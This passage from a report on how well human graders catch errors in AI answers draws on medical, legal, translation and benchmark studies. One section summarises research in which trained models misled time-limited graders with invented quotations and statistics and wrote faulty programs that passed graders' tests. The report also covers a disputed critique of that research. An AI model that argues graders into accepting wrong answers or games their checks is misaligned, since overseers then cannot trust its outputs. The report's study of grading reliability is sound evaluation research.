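The grouping into high and low accuracy is also less reliable than it looks, because the four physicians who judged the answers knew that an AI had written them. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians rated both the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source. Three physicians rated each answer in each condition, for a maximum accuracy score of 9.

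| | AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source shown | 7.00 | 8.12 |
| Source hidden | 8.11 | 8.24 |

Physicians who didn't know the source saw no significant difference between the two. Shekar and colleagues conclude that experts are biased against AI answers. That is plausible, but different physicians did the blind ratings, which may explain part of the change. Physicians who knew they were reading an AI's work may also have checked it harder and found real errors that the blind raters missed. No further review settled which ratings were right.

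The blinded physicians would probably have placed far fewer AI answers in the low-accuracy group, so some of the laypeople who called those answers valid may have been correct.

### Legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment in law. It used 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o and lawyers with expertise in each area answered all of them. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9, but the experiment did not check whether the advice was right.

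Fifty people who did not know the source gave the AI's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 for the AI and 6.82 for the lawyers. The effect sizes were 0.55 and 0.37 standard deviations of the difference between a participant's two ratings. If those differences were normally distributed, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave the AI's advice a higher average rating. Another 50 people who knew the source rated the two about equally, mainly because people rated the lawyers' advice higher when it was labelled.

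Length cannot explain the preference, since the lawyers wrote more (170 words on average, against 124 for the AI). The AI's sentences were harder to read by a standard measure, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they did not test this. In a separate experiment, 110 people tried to tell the lawyers' texts from the AI's and did slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would have ranked them correctly 59% of the time.

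The published examples show why preferring an answer is a poor substitute for checking it. One questioner's father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The AI accepted that name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer inferred that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of local traffic orders, and gave different advice. In another example, a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. The AI recommended complying with the council, while the lawyer pointed out that most fences within the height limits need no permission. Someone who does not know planning law can see that the two answers differ, but a buyer testing a chatbot usually has only the chatbot's answer.

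These findings do not give a false-pass rate, because the lawyers' advice may also have contained errors and people who preferred the AI's version may sometimes have been right. A law office could still conclude that asking clients or junior staff which of two memos they would rather rely on does not test legal accuracy.

Research from 2025 and 2026 is relevant but does not provide the missing number. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users check legal advice from AI. A minority compared answers across several models, and some posted the advice for other users to assess before acting on it. Others acted on it because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them. Comparing models is better than no check, but it misses errors that the models share, and the panel of nine AI graders often shared errors.

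A reader who relies on how sure a system sounds can be misled when it is confidently wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This high-confidence error rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that amendments had since replaced, much as a city's chatbot might quote last year's income limit.

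Even experts can miss serious faults on a first reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models sat the written part of an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which required them to draft a legal judgment. The exam jury at first thought the drafts looked legally valid, but then gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. Some drafts cited statutes that do not exist, and others applied real provisions to irrelevant points. The jury had the knowledge to find these faults but needed to look for them, and a busy lawyer reading quickly might not.

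### Graders with a few minutes per answer

Graders can miss errors for lack of time, even when they have everything they need to find them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged a model's answers about long passages. For each question, the model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. The grader had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far too long to read in that time. In a parallel task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

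The researchers compared the models' answers before and after training them on signals meant to imitate human approval. For the reading task, they tried two signals, one built from judgements of similar answers and one from general preferences about chatbot answers.

| Task | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific signal | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general signal | 46.7% | 70.2% |
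| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reported increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming are therefore percentage points. A reader who guessed between the two answers would accept half of the wrong ones. Graders did slightly better than that before the training and clearly worse afterwards, so the model's arguments were leading them to the wrong answer.

Some of those arguments contained invented quotations. One grader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The student's tests never triggered the error, so reading the results more carefully would not have helped.

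The evidence that ordinary training causes this is in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found major bugs in the training set-up. In the reading task, the software cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

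Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general signal, using a newer model and giving both programs the full text. The model's accuracy rose during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human grading or rerun the other two experiments. In a further run with the new model, they cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy was much lower than with the full text, but the original pattern did not return, so the choice of model or prompt may also have mattered.

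The original researchers replied that developers often shorten texts in training, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human supervisors with no time to read it. But the paper had presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither feature. It is now weak evidence that normal training on human approval makes a product harder to grade, and the size of the reported increase should not be applied to commercial systems.

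Graders did pass 65% to 70% of those wrong reading answers, whatever had caused the model to write them. The "before" figures do not depend on the disputed training, and they show careful, paid readers missing more than 40% of wrong answers when they had three minutes each, slightly more time than *MedHalu*'s graders had. The figures may even understate how many wrong answers graders missed, since the researchers counted a grader who was exactly 50% confident as having rejected the answer.

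In a more recent experiment, experts had an easier target but still missed many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with them. If an agreement score of 2 or lower counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In the terms used for the city's clerk, *m* was 56% and *f* was 10%. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they had spotted a problem with the AI's rating.

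Experts caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those that were off by two. This difference is a reason for caution about applying the older figures to current products. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the small models in the reading and programming tasks made many crude mistakes that a current system would avoid. If the remaining mistakes are subtler, a lay grader could miss a larger share of them, even though there are fewer.

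The table separates the studies that measured whether graders detected errors from those that measured only trust or preference.

| Study | Design | Graders | Type of error | Share missed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 500 health answers, each marked right or wrong | 30 laypeople and 30 people with health or medical degrees | Written on request by GPT-3.5 | Laypeople about 44%, trained graders about 26% (estimated) | Detection |
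| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* | Model answers judged within 3 or 10 minutes | 35 experienced readers, 10 programming students | The models' own wrong answers and faulty programs | 30% to 47% before training, 48% to 70% after (training set-up disputed) | Detection |
| *EduPanel* | AI ratings of teaching videos, some altered | Experts | Planted in the ratings | 56% | Detection |
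| Shekar and colleagues | Health answers by an AI or a doctor, source hidden or labelled | About 300 laypeople | AI answers that physicians rated inaccurate or debatable | 87% called valid, which is not a clean false-pass rate | Mainly trust |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Legal advice by an AI or a lawyer | 288 laypeople | Accuracy not checked | Unknown | Preference |
| Owens and colleagues | Observation of Reddit users | Laypeople with legal problems | Accuracy not checked | Unknown | Trust |

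## How scores change with the depth of the grader's expertise

Buyers usually decide by comparing a product's overall score with a threshold or with a rival product's score. Graders who miss errors may distort one comparison but barely affect the other. The fullest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have had both crowd workers and professional translators score the same systems.

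### Professional translators and crowd workers

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as people did. The paper defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between the scores that human graders gave to machine and human translations. The graders were bilingual crowd workers, who rated single sentences from 0 to 100. Parity is easier to reach under this definition when the graders are poor, because the worse they are at telling good translations from bad, the less likely any difference is to be significant.

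Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three non-experts, who were bilingual researchers without translation qualifications. The graders ranked a human translation, Microsoft's and Google's side by side, with the neighbouring sentences in view. Toral and colleagues then converted the rankings into ratings, where higher is better. For text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 among the professionals, a significant difference. Among the non-experts, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that could be due to chance even though this group made more comparisons. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254, against 0.130), but neither figure is high.

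The comparison used only five graders, so it is weak evidence about expertise in general. One professional was a native English speaker and all three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, so part of the gap may reflect differences in their command of English. The original test also had faults that better graders could not have fixed. About half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and on such sentences Microsoft's system did about as well as the human translator. Grading sentences in isolation also hid errors that appear only in context. As Toral and colleagues note, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) found a stronger preference for the human translation when graders read whole documents.

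Toral (2020) re-examined the claims made at WMT 2019, an annual translation competition, in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. He identified the evaluators' limited translation proficiency as one of three weaknesses in the original evaluation, along with too little context and the use of a reference translation. After a new evaluation that addressed all three, he rejected every claim except human parity in English-to-German translation.

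#### The same scale, two kinds of grader

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise. Crowd workers and professional translators rated ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from the 2020 competition, using the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Machines produced some of the sets and people produced the others. The averages below come from the published score for each set.

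| | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 3 human translations | 5.18 | 4.79 |
| English to German, 7 machine systems | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Chinese to English, 2 human translations | 5.06 | 4.32 |
| Chinese to English, 8 machine systems | 5.01 | 3.98 |

In German, the professionals scored human translations 1.11 points higher than machine translations, while the crowd scored them only 0.18 points higher. The professionals were stricter than the crowd on both, but they marked human translations only 0.39 points lower and machine translations 1.32 points lower. A buyer that required an average of 4.5 would have accepted all seven German machine systems using the crowd's scores and none using the professionals'.

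The ranking of the machine systems changed much less. In German, the crowd and the professionals ranked the seven systems in the same order, except that second and third were swapped. In English, both groups put the same two systems last, but the professionals ranked the crowd's top two fifth and sixth. The professionals' scores for the top six were within 0.06 points of one another, so the crowd disagreed with them only about systems that differed little. Inexpert graders may therefore be able to tell a buyer which of several products is clearly worse, while badly misjudging whether any of them is good enough.

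The competition's official results were further off. For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation rather than with the Chinese original. They ranked a professional human translation last of nine, while Freitag and colleagues' professionals ranked it second of ten, ahead of every machine translation.

The official German ranking also put last a human translation that linguists had written by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. The professionals placed it third, again ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to rate, though the official graders for German were a mixture of researchers and translators. Limited expertise can therefore cause false fails as well as false passes. A benefits clerk might fail a correct answer because it explains a rule differently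 from the office leaflet.

Professionals may recognise machine output and mark it down out of prejudice, even though the researchers hid the source. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and chatbots' advice on medicines, the expert evaluator recognised all 70 chatbot answers. The beginner recognised 69, so recognition alone would not explain why experts give lower marks than novices do. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals highlight each error in the text and label its type and severity, which leaves less room for a general dislike of machines to affect the scores. A major error added five penalty points and most minor ones added one. By that measure, the German machine systems had 3.3 times as many penalty points for accuracy as the human translations, and 2.1 times as many for fluency.

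The translation systems in these studies are out of date, but the reason the grading failed is still relevant. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that earlier studies supporting the use of crowd workers had them grade older, weaker systems. Those studies also compared the crowd workers with developers of translation software, who were usually not professional translators. An office should recheck its clerks' grading when it tests a much better chatbot.

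#### How much the professionals differed

Professional translators also differed in how strictly they scored. Of the six who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest averaged 6.27 penalty points per segment (roughly a sentence) and the most lenient 3.50. That is a wider gap than the one between the best human translation (3.43) and the worst machine system (5.85). Some of the difference may reflect the documents each translator received, although the researchers had balanced the workload. Because each translator marked all ten versions of the same documents, the differences in strictness had little effect on the ranking. But a buyer with a fixed threshold could pass or fail a product depending on which translator it hired.

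*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the pairwise agreement between these translators as 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. Both figures are far from perfect agreement but higher than those from simpler rating methods.

Freitag and colleagues estimated that, even with professional raters, closely reproducing their full ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. The same number of ratings was more useful when spread over more documents, with three consecutive sentences rated from each.

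### Research reports graded near and inside a specialist's field

A computer scientist can judge a report on computer science but may know little about its specific topic. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using reports from AI systems that search scientific papers and write long, cited answers. They recruited five freelance experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree.

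In the "near-expert" condition, four of the experts each graded reports on five existing questions they had chosen as close to their own field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five experts each wrote five new questions, ideally drawn from their own research, and graded the reports answering them. An AI grader scored the same reports. The researchers compared the reports in pairs and counted how often the expert's and the AI grader's marks agreed on which report was better, or that the two were tied.

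| What the marks measured | Agreement with the AI grader, near-experts | Agreement with the AI grader, deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of each paragraph | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of what the answer should include | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether citations support the claims they are attached to | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims have full support from their citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 66.7% | 58.7% |

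These figures measure agreement with an AI grader, not agreement among experts or accuracy. Deep experts agreed with the grader more than near-experts did on relevance, but less on the average of the four criteria. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI grader marks more like a near-expert than a deep expert. If they are right, a buyer that checks an AI grader against near-experts will overestimate how closely it matches a deep expert.

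The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The two conditions had 60 and 75 comparisons, so differences of 8 or 11 points could easily arise by chance. On relevance, the rank correlation between human and AI marks did not rise with expertise (it was 0.26 for near-experts and 0.23 for deep experts). The questions and one of the systems also differed between the conditions. The deep-expert condition did not include Elicit, whose reports had caused much of the disagreement between humans and the AI grader elsewhere in the study. Elicit's absence alone should have raised agreement, so the fall in the average is harder to dismiss, and the rise on relevance is weaker evidence of an effect of expertise.

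A follow-up experiment gives clearer evidence that expertise affects how graders respond to an AI's opinion. The researchers returned to the 20 reports with the most disagreement and showed the experts 151 passages where they and the AI grader had differed on relevance, with the AI's reasoning where available. The experts could keep their own mark, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own mark only about 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. Near-experts switched to the AI's mark significantly more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The statistical test treated the 151 choices as independent, but only five people made them, so it probably overstates the certainty.

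The AI's explanation may have been right, so switching is not necessarily a mistake. But it is another reason to hide earlier marks, including an AI grader's, from anyone doing a second check.

The experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations. When two experts ranked the same reports, they agreed on 55% of the pairs, with a pair counted as a disagreement if only one of them called it a tie. As with the translations, agreement was higher when the difference in quality was large, at 73% for two systems that clearly differed.

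### Where trained non-experts match specialists

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer the best evidence that specialists may be unnecessary for some grading. All three were doctoral students with training in political science. They used written coding rules to classify texts from 14 published studies, deciding, for example, whether a campaign message attacked an opponent or whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy. In three of the studies, they could compare their labels with those of the original researchers' coders. They found no sign that they disagreed with those coders more than with one another.

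Five specialists with doctorates also classified texts from two of the studies, on climate security and World Bank loans. Each specialist labelled 20 texts. Thirteen language models had mostly agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the other half.

| Share of identical labels | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided models |
|---|---|---|
| Between specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Between doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
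| Between specialists and doctoral students | 90% | 56% |
| Between specialists and crowd workers | 68% | 66% |
| Between crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

On the easy texts, the students were nearly interchangeable with the specialists, but the crowd workers were not, although everyone used the same rules. On the hard texts, the specialists agreed with one another on a yes-or-no question only 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The crowd workers matched the specialists slightly more often than the students did on these texts, but there were too few texts and specialists for that difference to mean much.

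The students were near-experts, in the terms of the research-report study, and they paid close attention because the research was their own. Training does not always produce such results. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics undergraduates spent a semester learning to classify how speakers express feelings and judgements, but they still did not reach high agreement. Most of them were not native English speakers. The task was also highly subjective, so experienced linguists might have disagreed as well.

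A buyer can also learn only so much from the political texts, because the task is different. A careful coder can decide whether a loan condition concerns fiscal policy using only the text and the definition, but a grader checking whether a chatbot has given the right income limit or a safe drug dose needs a fact that is not in the answer. Two attentive clerks who both lack that fact can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement because they doubt that every text has one correct label. That doubt is reasonable for political rhetoric, but not for the city's income limit, which has a correct value.

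Still, some parts of an acceptance test resemble text coding, such as checking whether an answer addresses the question or tells the resident where to apply. Clear instructions make these judgements more consistent. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of rules, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A careful clerk with good instructions could reasonably handle those parts, leaving the specialist to check the benefits rules.

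### Errors that experts miss

A specialist who knows enough to catch an error may still accept it when it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious each one looked. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

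The two groups were therefore less than 3 points apart until the AI was wrong, and then 26 points apart. A hospital that compared its reviewers on ordinary cases, where the AI is usually right, would see almost none of the benefit of experience. It would also miss how limited that benefit is, since even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a false suggestion. (That is not quite a false-pass rate, because a reader can reject the AI's rating and still choose a wrong one.)

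Other studies of clinicians have found similar results. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made significantly worse treatment decisions when they saw inaccurate AI predictions than when they decided alone. The effect was larger for advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, than for physicians. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an older study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

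These clinicians were using AI to make decisions, and a grader whose only job is to find errors should be more alert. But graders in an acceptance test usually start by reading the system's answer, so they face the same pull towards agreeing with it. For questions where an error would do the most harm, a specialist could write down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's. This takes longer, but it prevents the chatbot from influencing what the specialist expects and makes an omitted deadline easier to notice.

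Published evaluations often don't report how far their experts agreed. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked at 14 medical studies with expert graders and found that only four reported agreement between them. Only one released the individual marks, which would let others calculate it. A hospital that reads "physicians rated 90% of answers correct" in one of the other studies cannot tell whether a different group of physicians would have rated 80% correct.

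Bologna and colleagues measured agreement among six physicians who rated answers to 100 real patient questions, with three physicians rating each answer. Two language models and a team of doctors had each answered every question. The physicians' agreement on whether a whole answer was correct had a kappa of 0.74, which means that two of them chose the same one of three verdicts about 83% of the time. For the correctness of single sentences, kappa was about 0.9. Agreement on relevance was higher for whole answers, at 0.71, than for single sentences, at about 0.3.

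Physicians agreed least on whether an answer communicated risks and contraindications, with agreement of 0.24 when they rated whole answers. Judging this requires deciding which warnings are missing, and physicians can differ over which ones a patient needs. When they rated individual sentences, agreement rose to between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings.

The high figures for correctness may overstate agreement, like the city clerk's 82% agreement with the specialist. This version of kappa does not adjust for how common each verdict is, so if nearly all the sentences were right, physicians could score close to 1 while disagreeing about most of the wrong ones.

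### What an expert would catch

"An error an expert would catch" can therefore mean different things, and the meaning chosen changes both the true accuracy and the false-pass rate. In the city's first test, one benefits specialist found 20 wrong answers among 100, and the clerk had passed 14 of them. Suppose a panel of specialists then reviews the 20 and decides that five of those 14 were defensible readings of an unclear rule. That leaves 15 wrong answers, of which the clerk had passed nine. True accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, which meets the city's original threshold, and the clerk's false-pass rate falls from 70% to 60%.

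Suppose instead that the first specialist spends another day checking all the answers against the regulations and finds four more errors that both she and the clerk had passed. That makes 24 wrong answers, 18 of which the clerk passed, so true accuracy is 76% and the false-pass rate is 75%. The chatbot's answers and the clerk's marks are the same in every version.

A single expert working at normal speed is a fair standard for testing what a professional would notice in everyday use. That standard is too low for measuring how often the system is wrong, since even the Polish exam jury missed serious legal faults on its first reading. Graders need time and sources to catch that kind of error. Once someone has looked up whether a statute exists, a second opinion adds little.

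If the rule on whether a lodger's rent counts as income is unclear, a grader may not be able to settle the question by spending more time with the regulations. Asking several specialists can at least show that the answer is contested. The office should then record the question separately, because if it marked the chatbot's answer right or wrong, the score would depend on who graded it. A confident answer may still be a fault if the resident needed to be told that the rule is uncertain.

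## Re-audits of clinical AI evaluations

The city's specialist found four more errors when she spent another day on the chatbot's answers. Researchers who regrade evaluations of medical AI tend to find far more. The original graders were doctors, students, researchers and software rather than hospital buyers. Their mistakes still show how wrong a score can be, even when the people who gave it know more medicine than many buyers' staff.

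### Answers graded a second time

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, two researchers at the University of Southern California collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. For 140 of the answers, they used a prompt designed to make the model insert an error. They split each answer into sections at its line breaks, about eight per answer, so that graders would have to consider each part.

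Twenty people did the first grading: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then marked each of its sections. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew.

Two or more people graded each of 1,741 sections that made a claim. They disagreed about 402 and unanimously found an error in only six. GPT-5 then graded the sections. The researchers sent 834 sections for a second review, nearly all because the first graders had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Twenty-one general practitioners reviewed them, as did 156 people who had passed a fact-checking assessment and had to look for evidence. The practitioners confirmed errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

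The table shows the share of confirmed errors that the first graders had passed.

| First graders | Missed, by the practitioners' verdicts | Missed, by the fact-checkers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 63% | 65% |
| Students | 78% | 77% |
| Medical professionals | 88% | 89% |
| All | 79% | 80% |

The medical professionals missed the most, though the comparison is rough because each group graded a different selection of sections. A likely reason is that the professionals did not have to look anything up. A hospital that asks a doctor to read a chatbot's answers without checking them may gain little from the doctor's training.

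The first graders seldom marked a correct section as wrong. The published totals imply that *f* was only 1% or 2%. On average, a first grader found errors in about 8% of the sections, when roughly a third contained one by the practitioners' verdicts. A buyer relying on one such grader would therefore have measured an accuracy of about 92% when the true figure was about 67%. (The deliberately inserted errors make this text worse than ordinary chatbot answers.)

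#### How far to trust the second review

The grading instructions explain some of those misses. The researchers had told the original graders that they need not verify references and had not asked them to mark sections for missing information, but some reviewers counted faulty references and missing information as errors. Many of the errors were also small. Before reading the original graders' comments, the practitioners judged that 35% of the sections contained a mistake that would hinder the patient, and another 30% contained a mistake too minor to matter.

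The practitioners then read the comments. If they had found no error, or had said they could not judge without research, they had to decide again, assuming the comments were correct. They then reported errors in a further 20% of cases. Even if all of those additional reports were mistaken and the first graders had flagged none of them, the first graders would still have missed about 73% of the remaining errors.

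The reviewers' judgements were not fully reliable either. Two practitioners reviewing the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Nobody reviewed most of the sections that the first graders and GPT-5 had all passed. Any errors in those sections were not counted and would make the true miss rate higher.

Grading whole answers also hid errors. Among answers with three or more sections, most of those with the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section. The city's clerk gives one mark per answer, so she could correctly judge that an answer is mostly right and still pass a wrong deadline in its fourth paragraph.

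An incomplete set of marks can also make a good grader look useless. When the researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts only with sections on which all the first graders had agreed, 2% of the errors it reported appeared to be real. After the practitioners reviewed the disputed sections, the figure rose to 90%. A buyer that tests a new grader against its staff's earlier marks could therefore reject it for finding errors the staff had missed.

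GPT-5 alone was not sufficient. It caught 71% of the errors the practitioners confirmed, and the sections they reviewed had been chosen partly using its own reports. When the researchers ran it again, it typically caught 67%, and a Gemini model 59%.

The researchers also checked part of MedExpert, a collection of medical chatbot answers marked by experts. In the sections they checked, GPT-5 had reported errors in 65 that the experts had left unmarked, and practitioners confirmed errors in 51 of these. The practitioners also reviewed 59 sections where the experts had marked an error and GPT-5 had not. They found no error in 27 of those, so the experts may have produced false fails as well as false passes. However, MedExpert focused on clinical harm, and some of the additional errors were harmless, such as a claim about stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could matter, including a claim about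 how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

### Reference answers graded a second time

A buyer can avoid relying on a clerk's medical knowledge by storing the correct answers in advance. But any mistake in a stored answer then affects the results for every system the buyer tests.

Suppose a patient's record mentions a "history of" heart failure, and the question is whether the patient still has it. Heart failure is usually chronic, so the right answer is yes. But the software that prepared the reference answers treated "history of" as meaning that the condition was over, and stored "resolved". A system that answers "ongoing" therefore gets a false fail, and one that answers "resolved" gets a false pass. A system that says the patient never had heart failure is correctly failed, but only because its answer doesn't match the incorrect reference answer.

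The effect on the score depends on how often a system repeats the stored mistakes. Let *d* be the share of reference answers that are wrong, and suppose the system is equally accurate on questions with good and bad references. If the comparison itself is perfect and each question has one right answer, the system loses every right answer to a question with a bad reference, so *f* = *d*. A wrong answer passes only if the reference is also wrong and contains the same mistake. If *c* is the chance that a wrong answer repeats a bad reference, then *m* = *dc*, and:

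measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*dc*

Suppose 27% of the reference answers are wrong (*d* = 0.27) and the system is correct on 80% of cases (*a* = 0.80). The system scores 58% if it never gives the same wrong answer as the reference, and 61% if it does so in half of its errors on the cases with wrong references. Wrong reference answers therefore usually make a system's score lower than its true accuracy.

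The exception is a system whose errors coincide with those in the references. A system that gave the stored answer to every question, including the 27% with bad references, would score 100%, while one that answered every question correctly would score 73%, so a buyer comparing scores would pick the worse system. This extreme case is unlikely, but a milder version could happen if the same language model, or a similar one, wrote the references and answered the questions.

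#### Wrong answers in a medical calculation test

Language models helped write the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether AI can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. These scores help doctors decide, for example, whether to admit someone to hospital. GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic. Anthropic reported its models' performance on MedCalc-Bench when it launched Claude for Healthcare in 2026.

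In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) re-audited the 1,047 test questions in three steps. First, an AI model with web access checked each stored answer and the facts behind it five times. An answer counted as a likely error only if at least four runs agreed.

The same model then recalculated every score without seeing the stored answer. It could look up the scoring rules and run code, and had to decline to answer if the notes lacked the information it needed. The researchers kept a new answer if at least four of five runs produced it.

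Finally, three physicians calculated 50 of the scores on which the old and new answers differed most, with one physician assigned to each case. In most cases, the physician saw neither answer.

At least 27% of the test's original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. Physicians reviewed 50 cases and agreed with the original answer in 20% of them and with the recalculated answer in 74%. The researchers chose the most disputed cases for this review, so the 20% does not describe the whole test. The recalculated answers also needed review before being accepted, since the physicians disagreed with about a quarter of them.

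Recent models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the new ones. The formula gives a similar result, since a model that is right 80% of the time would lose about 22 points if 27% of the references were wrong. But AI also produced most of the new answers, so models that make the same mistakes as the recalculating model would score too high.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained one model on the original answers and another on the recalculated ones, then tested both against physicians' answers. The model trained on the recalculated answers scored 13.5 points higher, which gives some independent support for those answers.

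The method is useful to a buyer with little expert time because it directs physicians to the questions where they are most likely to find a mistake. A simpler version would recheck only the questions where the product disagrees with the reference. That would uncover false fails but miss false passes, which occur where the product and the reference agree. To find those, the buyer would also need to recheck a sample of the matches or have someone else answer the questions independently.

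#### A misread phrase in hospital records

The heart failure example comes from *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026). Stinard, an emergency physician, built a test of 400 questions about the records of 43 hospital patients. Software generated the first version of the reference answers, and physicians corrected 54 of them. When Stinard later reviewed the answers to a sample of 120 questions, he rated only 44% fully correct. Two other physicians reviewed a smaller set and found defects in 61% to 64%.

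The main cause was misreading "history of". In eight other questions, the software had attributed an illness in the family history to the patient.

Stinard also graded the tested models' answers himself. The models' answers were right in 59% of the cases with a wrong reference answer and 46% of the cases with a correct one, so the wrong references tended to be on questions the models answered relatively well. The program that scored the full test looked for keywords from the reference. Compared with Stinard's grades, it was too strict in 40% of cases and too lenient in 5%. Some of those errors came from its crude word matching, not from the references.

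The comparison between systems was more reliable than the scores. Stinard tested whether a model improved when given organised information from the patient's record. By his grading, the improvement was 35 points, and it was 41 points on items with correct references.

However, the comparison depended on who graded the answers. Stinard, another senior physician and a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) each graded the same 100 answers. Half came from a model that was given none of the patient's record.

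| Grader | Without the record, marked right | With organised information, marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% |
| Other senior physician | 24% | 54% |
| Resident | 64% | 66% |

The resident saw almost no difference between the two systems. Of the 50 answers written without the record, the resident passed 32 and the other senior physician passed 12. Even if the resident's 32 included all 12 of those, the resident passed 20 of the 38 answers that the senior physician rejected. By the senior physician's standard, the resident, a qualified doctor, had a false-pass rate of at least 53% on this weaker system.

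One resident cannot represent all residents, and this one may reasonably have used different standards from the two outside physicians. For example, the model without the record sometimes declined to answer, and a grader might give credit for that. The outside physicians also agreed with each other only modestly (kappa = 0.36). Whatever the reason for the difference, the resident's marks would not have helped a buyer choose between the two systems.

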